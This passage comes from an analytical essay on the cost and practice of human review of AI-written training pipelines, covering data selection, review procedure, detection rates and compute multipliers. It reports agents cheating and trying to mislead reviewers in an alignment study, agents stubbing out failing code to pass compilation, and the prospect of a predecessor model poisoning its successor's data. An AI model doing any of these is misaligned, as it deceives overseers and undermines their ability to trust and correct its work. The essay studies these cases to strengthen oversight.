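predicted loss = θ1·x1 + θ2·x2 + ... + θn·xn
```

Here x1 is 1 if the first document is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, and θ1 is the estimated effect of that document on the loss, averaged over the examples in the target tasks. The best 10 million documents, according to this formula, are those with the lowest θ.

Training many models on random subsets and fitting the formula to their losses could in principle give the θ values, but it would take far too much compute for the 217 million pieces of text that Engstrom and colleagues were choosing from. They instead approximated the values from gradients, which describe how each piece of text would change a model's weights, using four small models with 125 million weights each.

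Suppose θ is −0.002 for a textbook page, −0.004 for a forum reply and −0.005 for a garbled advertisement. With room for two documents, the selector keeps the reply and the advertisement. If a reviewer asks why the advertisement is there, the only true answer is that its θ was one of the two lowest. Someone might notice that the advertisement contains a question followed by an answer, and this might explain its θ, but the selector did not use that explanation.

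Real selections can look just as odd. When the target task was SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia passages, the selector's top choices included sales copy for leather sofas and a dictionary entry that broke down into repetitive nonsense. Two older methods, which looked for text resembling SQuAD, chose well-written passages about the Greek Bible and medieval churches, but the selector's choices trained a better model.

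### What selectors gain over readable rules

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this helped more generally by selecting data for three target tasks at once and evaluating the models on 15 benchmarks. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected data matched one trained on randomly chosen text with twice the compute. Methods that selected text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web pages did no better than random choice.

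All the text came from C4, a web collection already cleaned with simple written rules. Choosing text from it at random therefore roughly approximates a readable recipe, though not the best one people could write today. The gains were largest on reading and general knowledge, which resembled the target tasks, while accuracy on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag fell from 44.9% to 42.3%.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared many filters while keeping the model and training code fixed, so any difference in score came from the data. The table shows results for models with 1.4 billion parameters. CORE is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect.

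| Filter | Why a document stays | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | It passes rules against spam and similar faults | 27.5 |
| Rules, then PageRank | Its website is well connected by links | 26.1 |
| Rules, then AskLLM | A language model judges it suitable, using a written list of questions | 28.6 |
| Rules, then perplexity | A small model finds its text predictable | 29.0 |
| Rules, then fastText | A word-counting classifier finds it similar to chosen examples | 30.2 |

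At this size, a company that allowed only the written rules would have lost 2.7 points. The loss was larger at 7 billion parameters. With the better of two training settings, the fastText filter raised CORE from 39.7 to 44.1 and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 25.5% to 38.3%. Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so the model trained on the rule-filtered data scored barely above chance.

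Adding hand-picked sources to rule-filtered data did not raise its score to the level of fastText-filtered data. In another set of runs at 1.4 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia, books and similar material raised the score of a rule-filtered dataset from 25.1 to 26.5 but lowered that of the fastText-filtered data from 31.1 to 29.9.

Li and colleagues also asked people to judge document quality and checked which filters agreed with them. AskLLM agreed best, at about 82%, where chance is 50%. The fastText filters reached only about 73%, yet several of them produced better models. Surprisingly, when fastText used Wikipedia as its example of good text, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7, below the 38.3 that the rules achieved alone. With a mixture of instructions and plain-language explanations as the example, it scored 41.0. Reviewers should therefore be cautious about approving or rejecting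 a recipe based on how good its documents look.

Later selectors estimate each document's effect more directly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, calculated how the final loss would change if training gave slightly more weight to an example. The method adds a copy of the example if more weight would lower the loss and removes one if it would raise the loss. It does this for a random portion of the data, retrains and repeats.

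On a benchmark for choosing image-and-caption data, the method beat the previous best method by about as much as that one had beaten random choice. The gains were smaller when the researchers used it to choose instruction data for Gemma-2B, a small language model. Compared with training on all the data, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks and from 41.2% to 42.5% on MMLU. The researchers also saw signs of overfitting, which isn't surprising, since the method adjusted 270,679 counts to suit a handful of target examples.

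Much of a selector's advantage can disappear when good rules have already cleaned the data. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rate text by how much it helps other models learn. On poorly cleaned web data, the rater saved up to 46.6% of the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model, a compute multiplier of about 1.9. On C4, which rules had already cleaned, it made little difference on average, and some models trained on the rater's selection never caught up with the baseline trained without it. Training the rater also took 58.4% as much compute as training one 1-billion-parameter model, so the total savings would exceed the compute used to train it only on the second run.

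The DsDM selector achieved a multiplier of 2 on C4, but it was choosing data for particular tasks, while the DataRater was trained only to make models learn C4 itself faster. This suggests that written rules can do most of the general cleaning, but that learned selectors are harder to replace when a company wants specific skills.

Work from 2026 suggests the same. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) scores documents by the neurons they activate in an existing model. Across six benchmarks, its average compute multiplier was between 1.27 and 2.42, depending on the method it was compared with. The 2024 fastText filter is still a common baseline, used by both *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), which revisits the idea of choosing pages by their position in the network of web links, and *OPUS* (2026), which chooses data afresh at every training step.

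None of these experiments measures the legibility tax directly. That would require comparing a learned selector with the best rules that people and AI systems could write with similar effort, preferably on a model much larger than 7 billion parameters. For now, a company with well-cleaned data should probably expect the tax from banning learned selectors to be anywhere from almost nothing to a multiplier of about 2. The higher figure is more likely if the company is aiming for particular skills.

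### Recipes that AI agents wrote

So far, human researchers have designed the selectors. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, shows what AI agents write when they design the data themselves. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 agents retrain small open models to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed 1,601 methods, each of which had to train within about 30 minutes on one processor.

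Before each run, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" covering the method, the data and the reasoning. The system froze the text before any results came in, so the agent couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A separate AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out an important detail.

The best recipe against deception closed 82% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Its mini-paper has the forbidding title "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", but the idea is fairly simple:

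- Ask the model ordinary questions and record its own answers.
- Ask again with some pressure, such as a $200 tip for saying what the user wants to hear, and train the model to give the same answers.
- Plant a false statement in a passage, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, and train the model to correct it. Use the same passage with a true statement and train the model to carry on normally.
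- Mix in ordinary instructions so that the model doesn't learn to ignore them.

The paper gives a good reason for the paired passages. They differ only in whether the statement is true, so the model can't succeed by contradicting everything. It also names the public collection that supplied the prompts and describes the tables of 50 facts behind the planted statements. The finished dataset has about 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

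Someone who trains models for a living could follow this recipe, though the dense prose would slow them down. It would still fail the standard above because the paper omits the order of the examples and the number of each kind. Those numbers appear only in the code, so a reader of the paper can't tell what share of the data teaches the model to resist pressure. A human researcher's recipe for the same fault is no more complete, since it gives many quantities only as rough figures to adjust later.

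For all ten faults, the agents' methods became more complex as the runs went on. Later methods also scored higher, but when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the relationship between complexity and score weakened or reversed. A rule favoring simpler recipes might therefore not have lowered scores much here, although nobody tested one.

They did test a much stricter rule on data. For sycophancy, they allowed one group of agents to use only public datasets, word for word, with ordinary fine-tuning (training the model to imitate examples). This group's best method closed 6.0% of the gap, compared with 26.4% for agents working without restrictions. Most of that shortfall came from the limit on training methods, since agents that had to use ordinary fine-tuning but could create any data they liked did no better, at 4.5%. Allowing one extra technique, which trains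 the model to stay close to the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, raised the figure to 18.7%. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model, so the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% means little.

In a test closer to the case of a model training its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 designed data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best recipe closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The recipe used only about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets. At one minute per example, a person could read them all in 40 hours, while the roughly 300,000 preference pairs in Tülu 3, a published recipe for open models, would take 5,000 hours. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training,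 and the audit covered only ten faults.

A small, readable dataset can still come with an untrustworthy paper. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in eight of these the agent tried to mislead the reviewer. One agent wanted to use a pattern it knew came from a benchmark, and reasoned that it could defend the pattern as generic "if I diversify the phrasings enough". None of the disguised methods ranked near the top, but the attempts to mislead reviewers are a good reason to have someone other than the agent choose the examples in a recipe.

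### Publishing what a selector was trained to do

Since a complete ban could be expensive, a reasonable compromise is to allow a learned selector if the company publishes its training objective, its inputs and a readable summary of what it favors. Two of the selectors above show how this might look:

| | fastText filter | DataRater |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Tell 200,000 chosen examples apart from 200,000 random web pages | Help small models learn a dataset faster, as measured on text held back from it |
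| Inputs | 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, plus questions and top-voted answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | The dataset itself and eight models of 400 million parameters each |
| What it favors | Direct answers and explanations, more than encyclopedia or book prose | Clean, relevant text, without encoding or scanning errors |
| Cutoff | Top 10% of documents | Set separately for each dataset |

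The fastText entry is easy to understand. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains the filter in one paragraph, and the classifier is simple enough that a company could list the words and word pairs that raise a document's score the most. A reviewer can also check the reason for the cutoff, which is that keeping 15% or 20% of the documents gave lower CORE scores. Under the compromise, a company could use this filter and keep its full advantage over written rules.

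A reviewer learns much less from the DataRater entry. "Clean, relevant text" describes what almost any filter is supposed to keep, and the objective concerns the models' progress, not any property of the text. Calian and colleagues see this as an advantage because people can specify the result they want from training without working out how to get it.

A company could test such a summary by giving it to a new reader along with 100 pairs of documents, each with one that the selector kept and one that it dropped, and asking which one was kept. A reader who gets about 50 right, as expected from guessing, has learned nothing useful from the summary. Reviewers can also plant documents with known faults. Calian and colleagues did this in a small experiment by replacing varying amounts of text with random tokens, and the rater gave less weight to text with more noise. The company should also report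 how well the best available written rules perform, so that the people who sign off know what they would gain by accepting the selector.

### What the reviewer still cannot learn

Even a good summary describes only a selector's common preferences. Suppose one document in 10,000 expresses some unwanted attitude, and the selector doubles that share. A reviewer who reads 500 of the selected documents would most likely find none that express it, but a selected corpus of a billion documents would contain 200,000 that do.

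Small changes to training data can greatly affect a model when someone chooses them for their effect. In their metagradient work, Engstrom and colleagues used the same method to damage an image classifier by altering a small fraction of its training set. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best previous attack had reduced it only to 91%. A predecessor model could use similar calculations to look for data that would steer its successor. The DsDM study by Engstrom and colleagues proposes choosing data to improve fairness or alignment, but the same mathematics could also be used for harmful purposes.

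Reviewers should therefore examine the selector's target examples closely, because these define what it selects for. There may be only a few hundred of them, compared with millions of selected documents. Reading them can reveal an obviously wrong objective, but it can't rule out side effects that the objective doesn't measure.

The reviewer also can't be sure that a selector tuned on small models will affect a large one in the same way. Li and colleagues offer some reassurance about benchmark scores. They compared ten ways of choosing data and found that scores for models with about 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores at 7 billion. Their experiments didn't address whether a selector's effects on honesty carry over equally well.

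Methods such as *OPUS* and *DAiSy* (2026) pose a further problem because they select data during training, so there is no selected dataset to sample at the sign-off gate. Reviewers can approve the selection procedure and perhaps inspect its choices in a small trial run. To find out what data the successor was trained on, they would need a log of every choice, which they could read only after the run had started.

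## Reviewing a pipeline: procedure, capacity and delay

A pipeline can meet the standards for code and data and still contain the flawed reward function, so the people who sign off on it have to review it properly. They usually don't have time to read everything closely, so the order they work in matters, as does knowing how much reviewers tend to miss.

### The steps of a review

A sensible order is to read the design summary, trace one example from raw data to weight update, read in full the parts that set rewards and select data, sample the rest, rerun a small version, record questions and answers, and sign. Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence on training pipelines, but some evidence supports several of the steps.

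The design summary takes a page or two and covers the goal, the main parts and what has changed since the last pipeline. Reviewers read it first so they can catch a bad plan before they spend hours on the code that implements it. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) used data from a programming course and found that developers who reviewed their own designs caught 53% of the mistakes they had made while designing. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a process, developed with practitioners, for reviewing AI-written changes that touch many files. Its reviewers also start with an overview, then read single files and then short passages. Of 43 practitioners who watched a demonstration, 63% expected the process to reduce their effort, though nobody measured whether it did.

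A good summary can also lead reviewers to approve code they should reject. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 125 students and professionals chose between pairs of AI-written security patches that all passed the tests. Apart from correctness, participants favored patches that clearly explained the fix. Reviewers should therefore turn the summary into a list of claims, such as "the final test uses its own scoring function", and accept each one only after finding the code that makes it true.

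Next, a reviewer picks one training example at random and follows it by hand through the whole pipeline. Take the bus problem from the recipe above, in which a bus leaves at 9:40 and gets in at 11:15. The stored answer is 95. The problem passes both filters, which should already bother a reviewer who remembers the train problem in the final test. The model then writes eight replies, and the reward script scores them:

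| Reply | How many | Reward | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| "95 minutes" | 3 | 1 | More likely |
| "1 hour 35 minutes" | 2 | 0 | Less likely |
| "195 minutes" | 1 | 1 | More likely |
| "85 minutes" | 2 | 0 | Less likely |

The average reward is 0.5, and a common kind of training loop makes replies that score above the average more likely and the others less likely. Here it would push the model toward a wrong answer and away from a right one. The reviewer found this by doing the arithmetic, which took about an hour and required no theory about what might be wrong.

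Practitioners seem to value this kind of check especially for AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. The check fails if the predecessor picks the example or writes the trace, because the reviewer then gets a tidy walk-through of a case that works.

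The reviewers then read in full everything that decides rewards or admits data, which means the reward and evaluation scripts, the filters, the mixing proportions and the prompts for synthetic data. At least two people should do this separately, then compare notes. They should also be quick to send difficult code back, since a reviewer who approves a hard passage because nothing in it looked wrong has probably not understood it. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 participants, found that reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI had written the revision made no detectable difference.

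For the rest of the code, such as the parts that load files and save progress, reviewers read a random sample. If they read 10% of the functions, they have a 10% chance of reading any particular one, but about a 90% chance of seeing a mistake at least once if the same kind occurs in 22 functions. Sampling is therefore a good way to test whether the code is generally sloppy, but it will probably miss a single flaw. If reviewers find a serious mistake in the sample, fixing it is not enough, because the other 90% of the code probably contains more.

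The reviewers, not the predecessor, then run the pipeline at small scale from the files they read. This shows whether that code produced the reported results. A matching score doesn't show that the pipeline is sound, because the flawed reward function inflates the score every time. The reviewers should also read the replies that earned the most reward, since even a short run might produce some that are mostly lists of numbers. Other problems appear only late in a long run, so a small run will miss them.

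Reviewers write down their questions and the answers throughout the review. A human author could tell them what the code was supposed to do. An AI author can also give an account of its reasoning, but Gullstrand Heander and colleagues warn that it may be a confabulation, so where possible the answer should be a test result or a change to the code. An empty record is a bad sign, because if 30,000 lines raised no questions, nobody read them carefully.

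Finally, the named people sign a specific statement, for example that they have read the reward script in full and can explain what earns a point. The step has failed if they sign because processor time is already booked. Every part of the pipeline needs a person responsible for it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes. The rules should also require reviewers to withhold approval while doubts remain. In the survey, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts at the end of a review, and 19.4% would block a human-written one, so more than half would not block even an AI-written change.

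### How much human reviewers find

Much of the standard advice on reading speed comes from a study of code reviews at Cisco, the network-equipment company, in the mid-2000s. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Cisco's engineers reviewed most effectively at about 300 lines an hour or less, and their effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour. Those who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Reviewers were also less effective on larger changes. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends 200 lines per review, with a maximum of 400.

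These figures are old and come from code written entirely by people. They also leave out the defects that reviewers missed. An often-repeated estimate from a few years earlier is that reviews catch about 60% of defects, but that share would depend heavily on the kind of defect. Cisco's reviewers found about 15 defects an hour. At 300 lines an hour, that is one for every 20 lines, so many were presumably small.

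*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which most changes from code review improved structure or documentation, and only a small minority corrected what the code did. A pipeline review could therefore produce many findings and still miss the one mistake that affects the successor.

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written code, but it is less clear whether people review it more carefully. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners who each reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer when the code was complex, yet their eyes jumped just as far between fixations, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly. The files averaged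 77 lines and the limit was ten minutes each, so a reviewer had to read more than 450 lines an hour to finish, well above the speed at which Cisco's engineers did best. Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults participants found.

The labels in that experiment also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. Reviewers of a training pipeline should likewise see the paragraph that the person gave the predecessor, as well as the predecessor's summary of it.

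*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. About 61% received no visible review, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16%. The kind of project partly explains this. In projects that had both human-written and AI-written pull requests in the data, people took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind.

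But about a quarter of human comments on the AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones. Some people may also have read a change without leaving a comment. Few of these projects have as much at stake as a training run at a leading AI company, so the percentages may not apply there, but review figures from such a company would also be hard to interpret. Readers would learn little from a report that "100% of pipelines had human review" unless the company also said what the humans did.

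### Measuring a team's own detection rate

A company can find out how much its own reviewers miss by planting mistakes. Before a review, someone outside the team makes a copy of the pipeline, adds a number of known errors and keeps a list. The reviewers know that the copy contains some but not where or how many. Afterwards, the company compares their findings with the list:

```
detection rate          = planted mistakes found / mistakes planted
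estimated real mistakes = real mistakes found / detection rate
```

Suppose the reviewers find 14 of 20 planted mistakes and 21 real ones. Their detection rate is 70%, so the pipeline had an estimated 30 real mistakes, of which about nine remain. With only 20 planted mistakes, the true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88%, which puts the total number of real mistakes between 24 and 46. The company would need to pool several reviews before relying on the estimate.

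The calculation assumes planted mistakes are as hard to find as real ones, and this is easy to get wrong. When engineers at the telecoms company Ericsson put bugs into 15 code snippets to test an AI reviewer, it found bugs in every snippet, but *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes them as relatively easy to catch. Khojah and colleagues set a better example by planting faults that make the code do the wrong thing without an error message, such as using the wrong variable or calling the wrong function. A training team's best source of mistakes to plant is its own history of mistakes that somebody found too late.

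The company should calculate the share of planted mistakes that reviewers find separately for the reward script, the data recipe and everything else, because an average of 70% could include a rate of only 30% for the part that matters most. It should also count how often reviewers object to correct code. To keep the planted mistakes harmless, reviewers should work on a copy that can't start a training run, and a program should confirm that the approved files match the originals except for the corrections. Deliberately concealed flaws are harder to find than accidental ones, so the company should treat the measured rate as an upper limit on how often reviewers would catch sabotage.

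### What AI reviewers add

AI systems can read far faster than people. The Ericsson tool took about six seconds for 100 to 300 lines. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports a much better result, with AI reviewers accepting only about 1% of programs with a planted bug. The two figures are compatible because the planted bugs were in benchmark programs with a stated task and tests, while Anthropic's sample consisted entirely of bugs its engineers had already missed. A reward script is more like the code in Anthropic's sample than a benchmark program, since nobody has written down in full what it should do.

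In the benchmark, the AI reviewers also rejected 16% of the correct programs when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. If ten programs in a hundred contain a bug, people would receive about ten real warnings and 14 false ones, and would have to investigate all 24.

AI reviewers will at least open files that people skip. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One said of a finding that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". In another case, checking the code confirmed an AI reviewer's claim of data leakage, meaning that information from the test had got into the training data.

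People may then look only where the AI has pointed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. It would therefore make sense for people to finish reading the reward and data parts before they open the AI's comments, and to rely more heavily on AI reviewers for the code they only sample.

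### How long the reading takes

Suppose the predecessor has changed 30,000 lines since the last pipeline. At 300 lines an hour, reading them takes 100 reviewer-hours, or five working days for five reviewers who each read for four hours a day. Four hours a day is optimistic if concentration fades after one, and the reviewers would have to spread those hours across the day.

The result depends on how fast people read and how much they skip. Some embedded software engineers recommend reviewing 100 to 200 lines an hour. The last row of the table follows the procedure above and assumes that 3,000 of the lines determine rewards or control which data is admitted.

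| Reading plan | Lines read | Reviewer-hours | Working days for five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything once, 300 lines an hour | 30,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Everything once, 150 lines an hour | 30,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Critical 3,000 lines twice, 10% of the rest once, 300 lines an hour | 8,700 | 29 | About 1.5 |

These figures exclude the trace, the small run and the time reviewers spend waiting for answers. Rejections also add to the delay. If the predecessor rewrites 5,000 lines in response to an objection, reading the new version in full takes almost another day.

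Shorter code would help as much as more reviewers. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, revisited the group's early-2025 trial, in which developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. Their finished changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI as when they couldn't. Today's models may write more or less concisely. If half of the 30,000 lines are padding, having the predecessor remove it before the review would save 50 reviewer-hours.

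Meanwhile, the supply of reviewers may be shrinking. A 2025 Harvard Business School working paper, described in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, indicated that AI can lead open-source developers to spend more time writing code and less on tasks such as reviewing other people's contributions.

### Amdahl's law

Whether five days is a long time depends on the rest of the cycle. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster:

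```
S = 1 / (h + (1 - h) / a)
```

Here h is the share of the original cycle that stays human, a is the factor by which AI speeds up everything else, and S is the speedup of the whole cycle. For example, suppose a cycle used to last 100 days, including 10 days of human review. If AI makes the other 90 days of work 20 times faster, that work takes 4.5 days. The cycle now lasts 14.5 days, a speedup of 6.9, and review takes up more than two-thirds of it. If review took 20 of the original 100 days, the new cycle would last 24 days and the speedup would be only 4.2.

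Even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise these speedups above 10 and 5. With h at 0.2, making the AI five times faster, from a = 20 to a = 100, raises the overall speedup only from 4.2 to 4.8. Halving review time while a stays at 20 raises it to 7.1. A company in this position gains much more from cutting review than from better AI, which gives its managers a reason to cut review.

Anthropic cited the same law in June when it described human code review as a bottleneck. It expects that once AI-written code is as good as human-written code, people will stop writing code entirely and move to reviewing it. The bottleneck claim concerns code in general, and Anthropic did not publish the share of a training cycle that review takes up, so outsiders can't determine h.

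The formula assumes that the amount of human work per cycle stays the same, but in practice people adjust. Kwa calculated that if researchers had to do a fixed amount of other work for every line of code, and this work had originally taken half their time, Anthropic's output of code could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, so the other work per line must have fallen. A rule that somebody has to read every line at a fixed speed would prevent reading time per line from falling in the same way. Under such a rule, h could even grow. If the AI-written pipeline has twice as many lines as the human-written one, review takes 20 days instead of 10, and the speedup drops from 6.9 to 4.1.

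A company can offset part of the delay by reviewing finished parts while the predecessor is still working on others, or by developing a second pipeline while the first is under review. Both methods work less well when the successor is supposed to write the next pipeline, because it can't start until somebody has approved its own training run.

### How one engineer merged a million lines

In one recent project, AI agents wrote code much faster than the reviewers in these estimates could read it. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), described how he had Claude agents translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. The work took 11 days, with about 64 agents running at once at the peak, and added just over a million lines.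 Reading those at 300 lines an hour would take about 3,360 hours, or roughly eight months for the five reviewers above.

Sumner did not read them all. His confidence came mainly from Bun's existing tests, which were written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old program and the new one. On Linux, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. He merged the new version only after every test had passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. He also made sure that the tests were really running and that nobody had removed any.

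He also gave every agent that wrote code at least two AI reviewers, which saw the change but none of the author's reasoning. He told them to assume the change was wrong. One of the bugs they caught would have made the program free the same memory twice. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the process, and when something went wrong, he corrected the instructions instead of the code. When he asked for code that would compile, the agents began replacing functions that failed to compile with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to treat any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation as a mistake. He checked that the reviewers were catching real differences, and read a lot of the old and new code side by side.

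The rewrite still broke at least 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed. Most of these errors came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line ran an operation inside a check on its result. Zig always runs the operation, but the released version of a Rust program leaves out checks of this kind, so the operation disappeared along with the check. The version that developers use for testing still worked. A person comparing the two lines would have needed to know this detail of Rust to notice the error.

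Nineteen errors in a million lines is a very good result that careful human reading would probably not have matched. But the agents had a reference implementation to copy and more than a million checks to pass. A new reward script has neither, so people would first have to write the tests. They could collect 200 replies to word problems, including "195 minutes" and "1 hour 35 minutes", and agree on the correct score for each. At a minute per reply, the scoring would take a little over three hours, and the two-line reward function would fail the tests on the first day.

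## Measuring the performance cost

Reviewers' hours are easy to count, but the performance a company loses by requiring readable pipelines is harder to measure because the better but unreadable pipeline usually never gets written. To measure the loss, someone has to build both versions and compare the models they produce.

### What the legibility tax includes

The legibility tax is the difference in performance between models trained by unconstrained and legible pipelines at equal compute. If an unconstrained word-problem pipeline produces a successor that solves 62% of new problems and a legible one produces a successor that solves 60%, the tax is two percentage points. The time reviewers take to approve the legible pipeline, whether a day or a month, counts separately as review delay.

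The predecessor also uses tokens on clear names, documentation and rewriting. This overhead is separate and usually small. At ten tokens a line, a 30,000-line pipeline is 300,000 tokens. Writing it out 20 times would take 6 million tokens, while a large model trains on trillions.

Writing readable pipelines could still slow research if it kept the predecessor from trying new ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which research labor and compute for experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor. Under that model, a predecessor that spent a tenth of its effort on readability would make discoveries about 5% more slowly. The loss would appear as slower progress over many training cycles, not as a worse AI from any one pipeline.

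### An experiment with three arms

The most direct way to measure the tax is to give one predecessor the same task under different rules:

| Arm | Rules for the predecessor |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Write anything that raises the score |
| Legible throughout | Meet the written standard at every step of the search |
| Rewritten | Take each finished unconstrained pipeline and rewrite it to meet the standard, without further tuning |

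The first two arms start from the same code and get the same compute for trial runs. The experimenters log writing tokens separately, so documentation doesn't use up the budget for trials. They then use each pipeline to train a successor with equal compute and score it on problems that the predecessor has never seen.

Researchers find the compute multiplier by retraining the legible pipeline's successor with more compute until it matches the unconstrained pipeline's successor. If the unconstrained successor scored 62.0, and the legible pipeline's successor scores 60.0 with equal compute, 61.1 with 10% more and 62.0 with 20% more, the multiplier is 1.2. A multiplier is more useful than a difference in points because two points may be trivial on one test but take a year's work to gain on another.

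The experiment also has to measure how well people understand the pipelines. Qualified readers who have seen none of them take the new-reader test described earlier, with the same time limit for each arm. Without this test, the experimenters could report no performance loss for a standard that didn't make pipelines any easier to understand. If readers answered 70% of the questions correctly for unconstrained pipelines and 72% for legible ones, the standard would hardly justify even a tiny performance loss. The difference could well be this small today, since AI-written code is already about as readable as human code by default.

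Two searches under identical rules won't find the same pipeline, so each arm needs repeats. If scores typically vary by about one point from search to search, ten searches per arm would measure the capability loss to within roughly 0.9 points. That is enough to detect a two-point loss but not a half-point one. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 30 searches per arm. The rewritten arm needs fewer repeats because the experimenters can compare each rewrite with its original.

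The rewritten arm matters most for deciding how a company should apply the rule. If rewriting doesn't reduce performance, the predecessor can search without restriction and make the pipeline legible before the sign-off gate. If rewriting reduces performance but working legibly from the start doesn't, the standard should apply throughout. The scores also won't show whether the explanations in a rewritten pipeline are true. The predecessor has to supply reasons for choices it has already made, and it may invent some of them. Readers might then correctly answer questions about what the pipeline does but be poor at predicting the effects of a change.

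The capability loss will also depend on the readability standard. The data-selection results suggest that a rule banning learned selectors could reduce capability far more than one that governs only code, so the experimenters should test the two separately. They should also repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because a company will care about the loss on its largest run, which it can't afford to repeat 30 times.

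None of the studies of coding agents or data selection described so far ran these three arms. The Anthropic study of automated alignment researchers came fairly close when it limited some agents to public datasets and ordinary fine-tuning. But that rule restricted which methods the agents could use, and a forbidden method can still be readable.

### Turning a multiplier into months

A company worried about its competitors will want to know how far behind the rule would put it. The answer depends on how fast effective compute grows. Cotra defines this as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, with the gains expressed as the extra compute they are worth. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a company that needs m times as much of it has to wait until growth has supplied the difference:

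```
months of delay = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)
```

Suppose g is 10, as it would be if each year training compute tripled and better algorithms and data made each unit of compute about 3.3 times as effective. A multiplier of 1.1 then means a delay of half a month, and a multiplier of 2 means a delay of 3.6 months. The value of 10 is an assumption for illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. If g were 4, a multiplier of 2 would mean a delay of six months.

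In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

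Dividing the months by the speedup adjusts the formula for a change of pace. If the pace doubles, a year holds two years of the old growth, so a g of 10 becomes 100 and every delay halves. The table keeps the assumed g of 10 for the old pace and adds two of METR's estimates. The 1.9 estimate is based on Anthropic's own models, and the 1.4 estimate also includes models by other companies.

| Compute multiplier | Old pace | 1.4 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast |
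|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 months | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

These columns are based on the assumption that METR's index, which combines benchmark scores, rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Cotra makes much the same assumption.

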